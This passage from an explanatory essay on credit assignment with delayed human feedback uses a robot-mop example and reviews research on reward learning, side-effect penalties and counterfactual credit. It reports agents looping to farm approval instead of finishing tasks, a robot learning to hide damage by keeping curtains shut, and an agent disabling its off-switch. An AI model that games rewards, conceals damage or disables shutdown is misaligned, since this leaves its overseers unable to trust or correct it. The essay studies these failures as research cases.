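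All these participants were learning from their own choices, so they at least knew what they had done, whereas an owner who comes home to a marked floor doesn't know what the robot did.

### Delay and causal judgment

Research on causal judgment comes closer to the owner's task, because participants judge what made something happen. *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning* (Buehner, 2002) describes a well-known 1989 experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson. Participants pressed the space bar as often as they liked and judged how strongly this made a triangle flash. Each press had a 75 per cent chance of producing a flash, after a delay of 0 to 16 seconds. The longer the delay, the weaker people thought the connection was. When the delay was longer than two seconds, they rated the space bar no higher than in control conditions where it had no effect.

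This result looks discouraging because the delay was only two seconds, compared with 23 minutes between the mop and the button. But people who press a key on a computer expect an immediate response, so Buehner tested whether that expectation contributed to the effect. He repeated the experiment with a delay of 4 seconds and told half the participants that the triangle might light up late. The delay still lowered the warned participants' ratings, but by less than it did for the others.

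The procedure made delayed effects harder to detect. Once a press had triggered a flash, the program ignored further presses until the flash appeared. As a result, only 51 per cent of presses triggered a flash on average in the delayed condition, compared with 75 per cent in the immediate one. The figure was 41 per cent for people who hadn't heard about the delay, because they pressed more often. Some of the drop in ratings was therefore an accurate response to weaker evidence. Buehner and May (2003) make the same criticism of the earlier studies in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*.

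Buehner then changed the program so that every press counted, and analysed the results of 47 people. The delay now significantly lowered ratings only among those who hadn't heard about it. He concludes that knowledge of the delay can remove its effect. This is probably too strong, because informed participants still rated the delayed connection about 20 points lower on a scale of 100, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

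An experiment with children by Mendelson and Shultz (1976) resembles the choice between blaming the mop and blaming the curtains. In Buehner's description, an experimenter dropped marbles into two holes in a box, and a bell in another box sometimes rang. A marble always went into hole A 5 seconds or slightly more before the bell rang. Sometimes a marble also went into hole B just before the ring, but the bell never rang after a marble in B alone. Hole A was therefore the better explanation, even when the marble in hole B was more recent.

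When a rubber tube connected the boxes, children tended to choose hole A, presumably because they could imagine the marble rolling down to the bell. Without the tube, most chose hole B. The experimenter actually rang the bell with a hidden foot switch, so neither hole had any effect, but the children had to choose one. Adults may do better, but an owner who doesn't know that standing water damages wood is much like the children without the tube, and could easily blame whatever the robot did last.

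Knowing how long a process takes can also rule out recent events. In Buehner's example, salmonella symptoms usually start 12 to 24 hours after a meal, so undercooked chicken eaten an hour ago is unlikely to have caused them. Similarly, an owner who knows that a water mark takes about 20 minutes to form won't suspect something that happened a minute ago.

If the owner doesn't know the mechanism, they need to compare cases. A standard measure of how strongly an effect goes with a possible cause is ΔP, the difference between two probabilities:

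ΔP = P(mark, if the mop was left out) − P(mark, if it was put away)

In the earlier example of 100 episodes, ΔP is 1, the highest possible value, because leaving the mop out always produced a mark and using the bucket never did. The owner can't calculate it, though, because they know about the marks but not where the mop was each day.

### Replaying, pointing and explaining

A recording would provide the missing information. Suppose the robot filmed the floor throughout the 24 hours in the next-day version of the example. The owner can check the middle of the recording for the mark, discard the half that doesn't show the mark appearing, and repeat. The 24 hours contain about 57,600 steps, so 16 checks are enough to narrow them down to one. At 10 seconds a check, this takes under three minutes.

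That search removes the noticing delay but not the appearance delay, because it finds the moment the mark became visible, 20 minutes after the robot put down the mop. If the mop is still lying there in the picture, most owners would probably make the connection. Other damage is harder to trace this way. The frame in which a neglected houseplant first droops doesn't show that the robot caused this by not watering it for two weeks.

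Once the owner has found the right step and points to it, the program can assign that step the full signal, which solves the timing problem. Even a rough indication helps. If the owner says "about 23 minutes ago, give or take two", the program can divide the blame among 160 steps instead of the 1,200 in a half-hour window.

The TurtleBot's trainer had a crude way of doing this, since the choice of signal also determined how far back it reached. An even simpler version would be two buttons, one for "what you're doing now" and one for "something earlier". The second wouldn't identify the mop, but it would keep blame off the curtains. Maulhardt's separate displays of immediate and delayed rewards gave similar information and produced a modest improvement, which suggests that such labels help but don't solve the problem by themselves.

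Words can express distinctions that a timestamp can't. "Don't leave anything wet on bare wood" tells the robot that the surface matters and that a wet cloth would be just as bad. "You never clear up properly" shows that the owner is criticising the whole chore. But the robot has to interpret the words correctly, and after the second complaint it still has to work out what clearing up properly would involve.

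All these remedies take more effort than pressing a button. Many owners won't do a three-minute search over a small mark when a press takes half a second. The robot also has to keep recordings of people's homes for at least as long as damage may go unnoticed, which some households won't accept.

A confident mistake can also do more harm than a vague signal. Suppose the owner finds 40 marks over 100 episodes, correctly blaming the mop for 24 and wrongly blaming the plant watering for 16. The average signal for leaving the mop out is −24 ÷ 50 = −0.48, so the robot learns to use the bucket. But the average for watering the plants is −16 ÷ 100 = −0.16, so the robot also stops watering them, and they die. Spreading the blame thinly over many chores would hardly have affected any of them.

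Replay and pointing therefore work only if the owner can recognise the cause. They don't help if it happened off camera, or if the damage took two harmless-looking actions together, such as mopping the floor and turning up the heating. They also wouldn't help with the biased hiring agent, since a recording of any one interview might look reasonable. In such cases the owner can still report that the floor is marked or that the company has been hiring unfairly. That is more useful than a guess about the cause, if the learning algorithm can accept disapproval of a state without attaching it to an action.

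## Learning backwards from a disliked outcome

Value learning can use disapproval of a state without identifying the action that led to it. If the owner objects to a marked floor, the program records that a marked floor is bad. It then lowers its estimate of the situations that tend to lead to one, then of the situations that lead to those, and so on back to the moment when the robot chose where to put the mop. A short credit window does much less harm here, because the floor is still marked in the last second before the button press, even though the cause came earlier.

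The calculation uses the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total of the signals the agent can expect from that state onwards:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the predicted signal for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. In value iteration, a program starts with every value at zero and applies the formula to all the states repeatedly until the values barely change.

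Suppose that finding the mark brings a signal of −1, every other signal is 0, and the robot can't prevent the mark once it has left the mop. One step before the discovery the value is −γ, and k steps before it is −γᵏ. How much of the penalty is left at the mop depends heavily on γ:

| Discount factor | Mark found the same day (920 steps) | Mark found the next day (57,600 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
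| 0.99 | 0.01% | effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 40% | effectively zero |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even 0.01 per cent would decide the choice if the options were otherwise equal, but they rarely are. Suppose the walk to the bucket takes 10 steps and delays a signal of +1 that the robot would otherwise get at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the signal's value by 0.096, about 1,000 times the discounted penalty for the mark, so the robot leaves the mop on the floor. With a factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the signal's value by 0.01 and the discounted penalty is 0.40, so the robot uses the bucket.

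A designer can shorten the delay between the action and the penalty by applying the penalty when the mark forms instead of when the owner finds it. The program can do this once it has learned that marks are bad. The mark forms 800 steps after the robot leaves the mop, whether the owner finds it three minutes later or the next day. With a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty therefore keeps 45 per cent of its weight in both versions of the example.

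This choice also affects whether the robot learns to hide damage. If the program penalizes opening the curtains while there is a mark on the floor, a robot that plans ahead can avoid the penalty by keeping water off the wood or by keeping the curtains shut. Shutting the curtains doesn't help if the program penalizes the mark itself, but then the robot has to be able to detect marks, and the program has to infer that the owner was objecting to one.

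The penalty also moves back slowly if a program learns only from experience and updates each state from the next one it visits. It moves one step per repetition, so the program could mark 800 floors before the penalty reaches its use of the mop. An eligibility trace would speed this up. A program with a model of what water does to wood can calculate the values without the repetitions.

### How praise kept agents from their goal

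*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) presented VI-TAMER as the first algorithm to learn successfully from human signals while giving substantial weight to those far in the future. It learns the reward function R with TAMER's short credit window and updates the value of every state every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per step. It also needs a model of where each action leads.

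Earlier projects had given distant signals much less weight. Knox and Stone found discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 in most of them, and 0 in TAMER. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a signal one second away kept 13 per cent of its weight.

Knox and Stone attribute this to people giving more approval than disapproval. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more approval overall, and the other gave equal amounts. In an episodic task with a goal, this can make it more rewarding for the agent not to finish. If the agent can keep circling and collect an average of 0.5 per step, the circle has a value of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50 with a discount factor of 0.99, and an infinite value with a discount factor of 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives no more approval. Knox and Stone call such a loop a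 positive circuit.

They first tested this on reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers, using each one to train new agents with different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. But these trainers had been teaching myopic agents and might have given different signals to an agent that planned ahead.

In a second experiment, online recruits trained VI-TAMER agents in a grid world with 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal takes 19 steps. Agents again did worse as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, but the one between 0 and 0.7 was not. Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one positive circuit. Most people training agents with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more disapproval than approval, but half of the mainly disapproving trainers still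 created a positive circuit. The 2013 paper reports a lower proportion of trainers with a positive circuit, 66.7 per cent. The later article reports that figure as the proportion who gave mostly approval.

A household robot could have a similar problem. If the owner gives +2 for every mopped floor and −1 for every mark the robot leaves, a robot that plans ahead gains by mopping the same floor repeatedly, even if it leaves a mark each time. Value learning adds approval and disapproval together, so enough approval for mopping can outweigh the disapproval of the damage.

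Knox and Stone then changed the task to a continuing one. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start without the episode ending, so it could count the approval it would get on later runs. In a continuing task, adding the same amount to every signal doesn't change the best policy, so a generous trainer should do less harm. Performance was now similar for all discount factors below 1, and 0.99 had the highest success rate.

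Discount factors near 1 also had an advantage. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the task, blocked the shortest route and checked whether they could still reach the goal:

| Discount factor | Agents trained | Reached the goal five times in 300 steps | Reached it with the route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

None of the agents with discount factors of 0 or 0.7 found another route. Those with 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was, while most of the others had learned only which way to move from each square. This is probably the best reason to plan ahead for side effects. If a robot has learned that marks are bad and can predict that a wet cloth would leave one on wood, it could avoid leaving the cloth there without needing a separate complaint.

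A continuing task also suits the next-day version of the mop example, because a signal can affect the value of anything that came before it, even on an earlier day.

Scaling up is difficult. With 30 squares, a program can update every value many times per step, but in larger tasks it usually has to focus on states near the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone tried this in the continuing task, agents took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the original VI-TAMER. The local version planned in sequences of 40 steps, while the mop and the mark are 800 steps apart. Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications and see planning ahead as a subject for research. Their trainers watched the agents live, so the experiments didn't test late disapproval.

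### When the state leaves out the cause

Value learning fails at any discount factor if the robot's description of its situation leaves out the wet mop. Suppose the description covers only where the robot is, what it is holding and whether the floor has a mark. Just after the robot leaves the mop on the floor or puts it in the bucket, it is standing empty-handed in a room with an unmarked floor. The program treats both situations as the same state and gives them the same value, so it can't learn to prefer the bucket. In its data, unmarked floors sometimes become marked for no apparent reason.

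The blame then moves back to the last choice that the program can connect with marks. Suppose the robot leaves the mop out half the time, each mark brings a penalty of −1, and the discount factor is 0.999. The values are:

| What the robot does | State records the wet mop | State leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mops, then leaves the mop on the floor | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Mops, then puts the mop in the bucket | 0 | −0.22 |
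| Doesn't mop | 0 | 0 |

Without a record of the mop, the robot learns to stop mopping, unless praise for clean floors outweighs the penalty.

The record also has to last until the damage appears. If the robot picks up the mop after 10 minutes, its state must still show that the wood is damp. To learn why a houseplant wilted, it needs to keep a record of the last watering for two weeks. A wide credit window or a slow trace doesn't need these intermediate records because it assigns blame directly to the original action, but it spreads the blame very thinly across many actions.

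Recording everything isn't practical, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty such facts multiply it by about a million.

### Penalties for immediate side effects

One line of side-effect research avoids the delay by restricting which effects it considers. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed that agents learn a penalty for side effects from human feedback after deployment. A longer account, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, limits this method to effects that someone can observe immediately after an action. The method has three steps:

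1. The agent collects feedback about particular actions in particular states. In the approval version, it picks state-action pairs at random and asks a person whether each is acceptable. Approved pairs get a penalty of 0, and disapproved ones get a fixed penalty.
2. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the penalty for pairs that nobody has judged.
3. The agent makes a new plan that gives priority to its assigned task but accepts a limited loss on it to reduce the penalties. This allowed loss is the slack.

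A program can calculate the least slack needed to avoid a side effect by comparing the best plan overall with the best plan that avoids every harmful action. For example, if going round a rug takes 14 steps and crossing it takes 10, the slack is 4. If no plan avoids every harmful action, the side effect is unavoidable, and the user has to decide how much loss to accept.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks: pushing a box without dirtying a rug, and driving without splashing through puddles. An idealised "oracle" gave the person's answers. With 500 questions, strict approval greatly reduced the penalties. A more lenient version, which objected only to severe effects, did less well because the agent never learned about the mild ones. Correcting the agent as it worked needed the least feedback, but somebody had to watch constantly. When side effects were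 unavoidable, strict approval became less useful because it penalised mild and severe effects equally.

Asking a person about a specific action removes the temporal credit assignment problem, because the answer clearly refers to that action. But like TAMER, this method relies on the person to foresee any delayed damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that people may find it hard to judge isolated actions.

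The state also has to contain the information that the feedback depends on. In the experiments, learning suffered when the type of floor surface was removed from the box-pushing agent's state, or puddles and pedestrians from the driving agent's. This happened because the same state and action, as the agent represented them, could then receive conflicting feedback.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) later kept the restriction in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, which defines side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" and assumes that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate. Their agent chooses which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. It weighs what it would learn against the effort for the person and the chance of getting an answer. In four simulated tasks, with mostly simulated feedback, it did about as well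 as the alternatives or better. The experiments don't show whether real owners would know the answers.

The word "immediate" excludes two kinds of side effect, which pose different problems. The mop's effect is delayed, but a single action causes it, so a penalty for that action would be enough if the agent could learn that penalty. The biased hiring agent may do harm only through many decisions together, so no penalty for a single decision can properly represent the harm, even if people notice the bias quickly.

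### One rating for a whole day

An owner who can't identify the harmful action can still rate the day as a whole. The simplest way to learn from such ratings is to assume that each is a sum of contributions from everything the robot did:

rating = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of times the robot took the first kind of action, and r₁ is the unknown contribution of each occurrence. Each day provides one equation. For example, the robot might leave the mop out and open the curtains on a day rated −1, and use the bucket and open the curtains on a day rated 0. If using the bucket is taken as neutral, the equations give −1 for leaving the mop out and 0 for opening the curtains. The delay doesn't appear in the equations, provided that the owner rates the right day.

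The main practical difficulty is the number of days needed. With 1,000 kinds of action, the program needs at least 1,000 suitably different days. Ratings also vary for unrelated reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the robot chooses each habit at random, the estimate for one yes-or-no habit has a standard error of about 2 × 0.3 ÷ √n after n days. After 100 days this is 0.06, small enough to identify a habit that lowers the daily rating by 0.8. Identifying a habit that lowers it by 0.08 as clearly would take 10,000 days, or 27 years.

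The assumption that contributions add up is also often false. Suppose damage occurs only when the robot both mops the floor and turns up the heating, and that it does each independently on half of all days. The best-fitting sum assigns −0.5 to each action and adds a constant of +0.25. It therefore predicts a rating of −0.25 on days when the robot only mops, although those days are harmless.

A looser assumption is that the probability of a complaint depends on the total and rises steeply once the total passes some level. This can represent an owner who tolerates a little of something but not a lot. It also makes planning harder, because the best action depends on the running total, so the agent's state has to include it.

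### Side effects that depend on history

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, presents a method for side effects that a sum of single penalties can't represent. The example is again the self-driving car that speeds through puddles, which people may tolerate occasionally but not often. In one experiment, speeding through puddles is a mild side effect if it takes up more than 25 per cent of the route with no pedestrians nearby, and a severe one if there are pedestrians.

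On a 100-step route, speeding through puddles for 26 steps would count as a mild side effect, but speeding through them for 24 would not count at all. If each of these steps had a penalty of 1/26, the route with 24 would still get 92 per cent of the penalty for the route with 26.

Srivastava and colleagues instead label each complete trajectory as having no side effects, mild ones or severe ones, then train a finite state controller to predict the label. The controller is a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. It moves between nodes as it reads the trajectory, and its only memory is its current node.

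Two ordinary nodes would be enough for the mop example. The controller starts in the first node and moves to the second when the robot leaves a wet mop on bare wood. It stays there for the rest of the day, whether that lasts 10 steps or 10,000, and then predicts a mark.

The controller reads a short list of yes-or-no facts instead of the full state. A designer supplies the list, which includes whether the car is going fast and whether it is in a puddle near pedestrians. If the household robot's list left out wet mops, its controller could not learn about them.

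The nodes have no meaning in advance, and the training data contains only trajectories and their labels. The program therefore learns by expectation-maximisation, a method for data with hidden parts:

1. It starts with a guess at the probability of each move between nodes and of each final label.
2. For every labelled trajectory, it calculates how likely the controller was to have been in each node at each step, given the facts along the way and the label at the end.
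3. It changes each probability to match those results. For example, if the controller is expected to have been in node 1 on reading a certain fact 50 times, and to have moved to node 2 on 40 of them, the probability of that move becomes 0.8.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

The credit assignment happens in step 2, where the final label changes the interpretation of earlier steps.

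The agent then plans with the controller's node as part of its state. Eight nodes multiply the number of states by eight, but recording each possible history would require far more states. The plan maximises performance on the assigned task while keeping the expected frequency of each kind of side effect within an upper limit and the loss in performance within an allowed slack.

In simulation, the controllers predicted most labels correctly, and the resulting plans avoided the side effects:

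| | Pushing a box | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the controller | 8 | 7 |
| Trajectories used for training | 75 | 300 |
| Correct labels on new trajectories | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| Runs with a severe side effect under the original plan | 95% | 100% |
| Runs with any side effect under the new plan, with a slack of 20% | 0% | 0% |

Controllers with only four nodes got about 67 per cent of the labels right. The planner found no solution to the box-pushing task when the slack was 15 per cent.

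Srivastava and colleagues compared this with the 2020 method, which still caused side effects in at least 94 per cent of runs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of remembering history, because the 2020 method did just as badly in their tests with immediate side effects. The 2020 method divides the slack between states, and with a discount factor of 0.99, each state gets only 1 per cent of the total. In one small test, the agent could avoid dirtying a rug by wrapping the box, which carried a penalty of 5. The total slack was also 5, but only 0.05 was available in any one state, so the 2020 method didn't allow the wrapping.

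Discounting creates another problem for long episodes, because the limit applies to the discounted frequency of side effects and the label comes at the end of the episode. If each episode were a day of 920 steps and the discount factor were 0.99, a robot that marked the floor every day would have a discounted frequency of only 0.0001, well within a limit of 5 per cent. Setting the limit to zero, as in the main experiments, avoids this problem.

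A household version would also need accurate labels. Srivastava and colleagues leave noisy training data to future work. In the mop example, nobody finds 10 of the 50 marks, so those days would be labeled "no side effect". If a mark is found a day late, the side-effect label could also go on the wrong day's trajectory.

Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, uses a table to represent immediate side effects and a finite state machine to represent those that depend on history.

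### Dividing a final rating between steps

Reward redistribution turns a rating given at the end of the day into a separate reward for each step, which ordinary reinforcement learning can use. One method trains a predictor to estimate the final rating from what has happened so far, then gives each step a reward equal to the change it caused in the prediction.

In the earlier example, the robot left the mop out in half of 100 episodes, and the owner found 40 of the 50 marks, 30 of them as the curtains opened. If each episode with a complaint has a rating of −1 and the others 0, a perfect predictor would give these results on a day when the robot leaves the mop out:

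| Event | Predicted rating afterwards | Signal for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The day begins | −0.4 | none |
| The robot leaves the mop on the floor | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| The curtains open and the owner finds the mark | −1 | −0.2 |
| The curtains open and the owner misses the mark | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The owner finds the mark at the curtains on 60 per cent of these days, so the average signal for opening them is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. Putting the mop in the bucket raises the prediction from −0.4 to 0, a signal of +0.4. The program therefore learns that the bucket is better by 0.8 and, on average, learns nothing for or against opening the curtains. If the robot sometimes kept the curtains shut, opening them would still get some blame, because it makes a complaint more likely.

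The signals always add up to the final rating minus the first prediction, even if the effects of the actions aren't additive. If damage occurs only when the robot both mops and turns up the heating, the predictor can predict the full drop in the rating once both have happened. Suppose the robot mops first and does each independently on half of all days. On a day when it does both, mopping gets −0.25 and turning up the heating gets −0.5, although both were equally necessary for the damage.

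The predictor is hard to train because it has to learn from the ratings that the mop matters, and retain that information until the rating arrives. If its predictions didn't depend on the mop, leaving the mop out would produce a signal of zero, and the prediction would fall only when the owner found the mark.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeCredit*, emphasise that a final outcome doesn't determine how to divide it, since many divisions give the same total. They train simulated walking and swimming bodies that receive only one score, R, at the end of each episode. The signal for step t is:

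signal = R × pₜ

The shares pₜ are all positive and add up to 1. The program chooses them using the activity of the agent's neural network, whose artificial neurons build up a charge and fire. It also uses how much the body moved and how much effort each action took. When R is negative, the steps that score lowest get the largest shares.

In four simulated tasks, with five runs of each, the method's final scores were 723 to 1,781 per cent higher than those of a similar network that learned directly from the final score. The percentages are so large partly because that network learned so little. In the swimming task, the method also scored 113 per cent higher than a version that received a signal at every step.

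The body's own movement is a sensible guide when the score depends on moving well. It would help less with the mop, since letting go of a handle takes little effort and the mark forms while the robot is doing something else. Because every share is positive, each step on a day with a complaint would also get some blame, even putting another wet cloth safely in the bucket. A simulator can also produce as many scored episodes as training needs, whereas a household produces about one a day.

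## Finding the cause by comparing what would have happened

Counterfactual attribution would clear the robot of blame for putting the wet cloth in its bucket, even on a day with a complaint, because the floor would have had the same mark anyway. Under this approach, an action is to blame to the extent that the disliked outcome would have been less likely without it:

blame = P(outcome, given what the agent did) − P(outcome, if it had acted differently at that step)

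Everything else that affected the outcome has to stay the same in both cases. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Abduction: infer the outside factors behind what happened, such as how dry the air was that day.
2. Intervention: change the one action.
3. Prediction: work out what would have followed with the same outside factors.

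For the mop and the curtains, this reverses the result of a short credit window:

| Action | Time before the button press | Credit in TAMER | Chance of a mark with the action | Chance without it | Counterfactual blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the mop on the floor | 23 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opening the curtains | under a second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Closeness in time is often a reasonable guide to cause and effect, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges, but it is only a rule of thumb. The formula for blame doesn't include the length of the delay.

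The answer depends on which outcome we are explaining and which alternative action we compare against. For example, opening the curtains can cause a complaint but not a mark. Leaving the mop on the floor is fully to blame compared with using the bucket, but not at all compared with leaving it on another bare board.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

One answer to the second problem is to use inaction as the alternative. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, do this in a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one from any situation. The penalty for action a in state s is:

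penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could still get for goal i, and the sum runs over all the goals. The program divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts it from the reward for the assigned task.

This one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

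| Comparison | Value after disabling the switch | Value after doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, then the best actions for the auxiliary goal | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 | 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 | 1 |
| One step, then inaction until the shutdown is due | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The one-step penalty is small because an agent that did nothing at first could still disable the switch at the second step. To measure the delayed effect, the program has to compare what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout. The gap between the two penalties widens as the discount factor rises. At 0.996, the value used in the experiments, the one-step penalty would be 1 and the penalty from the longer comparison would be 250.

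Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five small grid worlds, one of which contained an off-switch. The version that compared sequences of inaction up to the ninth step had the best outcome in all five. Another version, which learned without a model and compared single steps, disabled the off-switch. They attribute this to the delayed effect. The successful version had a perfect model of its world, so the experiments don't show how well the comparison works with a learned one.

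The mop example is much like the off-switch example. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the floor is unmarked. Just after leaving the mop, the robot could still pick it up before it marks the floor, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of about 0. If the comparison stopped at the ninth step, the floor would still be unmarked whether or not the robot had left the mop. If it ran for 800 steps, the floor would be marked by the end, and with a discount factor of 0.999 the value of the auxiliary goal would then be 0 instead of 1,000.

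However, the method never penalises inaction, even when it causes harm, as when a robot lets a houseplant die by not watering it. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted doesn't solve the problem either. In another of the grid worlds, agents using that comparison saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke as it would have done without them.

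The calculation needs a model but no human signal, so it works before anybody has complained. However, it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and penalises both. Late disapproval could help identify the bad ones. Turner and colleagues mention negative feedback after each mistake as an older way to prevent side effects, and note that it raises a credit assignment problem. If the program can infer that the owner was objecting to the mark, it can add "keep the floor unmarked" as an auxiliary goal and use the comparison to find the actions that threaten that goal.

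### Working back from the outcome to the action

A program can also estimate an action's influence from experience, without predicting how water affects wood. Harutyunyan and colleagues reverse the usual question in reinforcement learning. Instead of predicting where an action will lead, their program estimates how likely it is that the agent took the action, given where it ended up. They call this probability the hindsight distribution, h(a | x, y), where x is the state in which the agent chose action a and y is a later state. Dividing it by the policy's usual probability of the action, π(a | x), gives a measure of relevance:

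h(a | x, y) ÷ π(a | x) = P(reaching y after a) ÷ P(reaching y in general)

A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. Suppose the robot chooses at random where to put the mop and whether to open the curtains, and later finds a mark on the floor:

| Choice | Usual probability | Probability given the mark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mop on the floor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
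| Put the mop in the bucket | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the curtains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave the curtains shut | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The program multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrived:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + average of Σ γᵏ × [h(a | x, xₖ) ÷ π(a | x)] × rₖ

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward, rₖ is the reward k steps later in state xₖ, and the average is over everything the agent does under its normal policy. Half of all days have a penalty. If each mark brings a penalty of −1 and the discount factor is 1, leaving the mop on the floor has a value of 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −1, and using the bucket has a value of 0. Both curtain choices have a value of −0.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

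One day's experience updates every option, which is useful. A day with a mark lowers the value of leaving the mop out, and the ratio of 0 makes that day evidence for the bucket too.

The program has to learn h by training a classifier to predict the action from an earlier and a later state. This is often easier than learning to predict whole future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. But the later state must record the mark. If it records only the complaint, opening the curtains would have a ratio between 1.2 and 1.6 at the earlier rates for finding marks, and would again get some of the blame. The agent also has to vary its behaviour. If it always leaves the mop on the floor, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio, whatever the mop does to the wood.

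Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a simple delayed effect. The agent made one important choice, then passed through states that looked the same whatever it had chosen, and found out only in the last state whether it had chosen well. A method that estimated each state's value from the next few steps couldn't learn the task, because the middle states didn't show which choice the agent had made. A method that waited for the complete result could learn it, but random rewards along the way made learning less reliable. Hindsight credit based on states was least affected by that noise. The experiment demonstrates the principle clearly, but its chains had only three to five steps, so it is weak evidence about delays of 800 steps.

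### Taking luck out of the comparison

Many things besides the robot's actions affect how the owner rates a day. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce all her mistakes. After the game, Alice knows how good her teammate was and can allow for that when judging her own play, even though she didn't know it beforehand.

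Their method subtracts a baseline that depends on such hindsight information, Φ:

learning signal = G − V(x, Φ)

G is the total reward that followed the action, and V(x, Φ) is the average total in that state when the hindsight information is Φ. Suppose a mark from the mop lowers the day's rating by 1, and a guest's dripping umbrella lowers it by 4. Each happens on half of all days, independently of the other:

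| What happened | Rating | Signal with an ordinary baseline of −2.5 | Signal with a baseline that allows for the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop on the floor, wet umbrella | −5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Mop on the floor, no umbrella | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mop in the bucket, wet umbrella | −4 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mop in the bucket, no umbrella | 0 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

Both baselines favour the bucket by the same amount on average. But with the ordinary baseline, the robot gets a positive signal for leaving the mop out whenever there is no umbrella, and these errors take many days to cancel out. With the hindsight baseline, the signal is correct every day.

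The hindsight information Φ must not reveal which action the agent took. If Φ included the mark on the floor, the baseline would already account for the damage, so the learning signal would be 0 and the robot would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues prevent this by training a second network to predict the action from Φ, and penalising the first network when those predictions are better than the policy's probabilities. They prove that if Φ is independent of the action, the policy update is correct on average and the learning signal varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline.

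In the main test of the hindsight method, the agent could pick up a key in one room, then collected apples in a second, and opened a door in a third if it had the key. Picking up the key brought no immediate reward, opening the door earned a reward of 1, and each apple earned either 1 or 10, depending on the episode. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 per cent of the time, while the hindsight method learned to do so quickly and consistently. In a simpler task with very little randomness, the hindsight method did slightly worse than it did in noisier versions, because Φ still contained traces of the action and so some of the agent's own influence was wrongly treated as luck.

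A program can also use a model to hold chance events constant. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models that edit a recorded experience instead of simulating a new one. An ordinary simulation of the day with the mop in its bucket might or might not include a guest with an umbrella, so comparing two simulated days would mix the effect of the mop with the effect of the guest. A counterfactual model starts from the recorded day, keeps the guest and changes only what depends on where the mop was.

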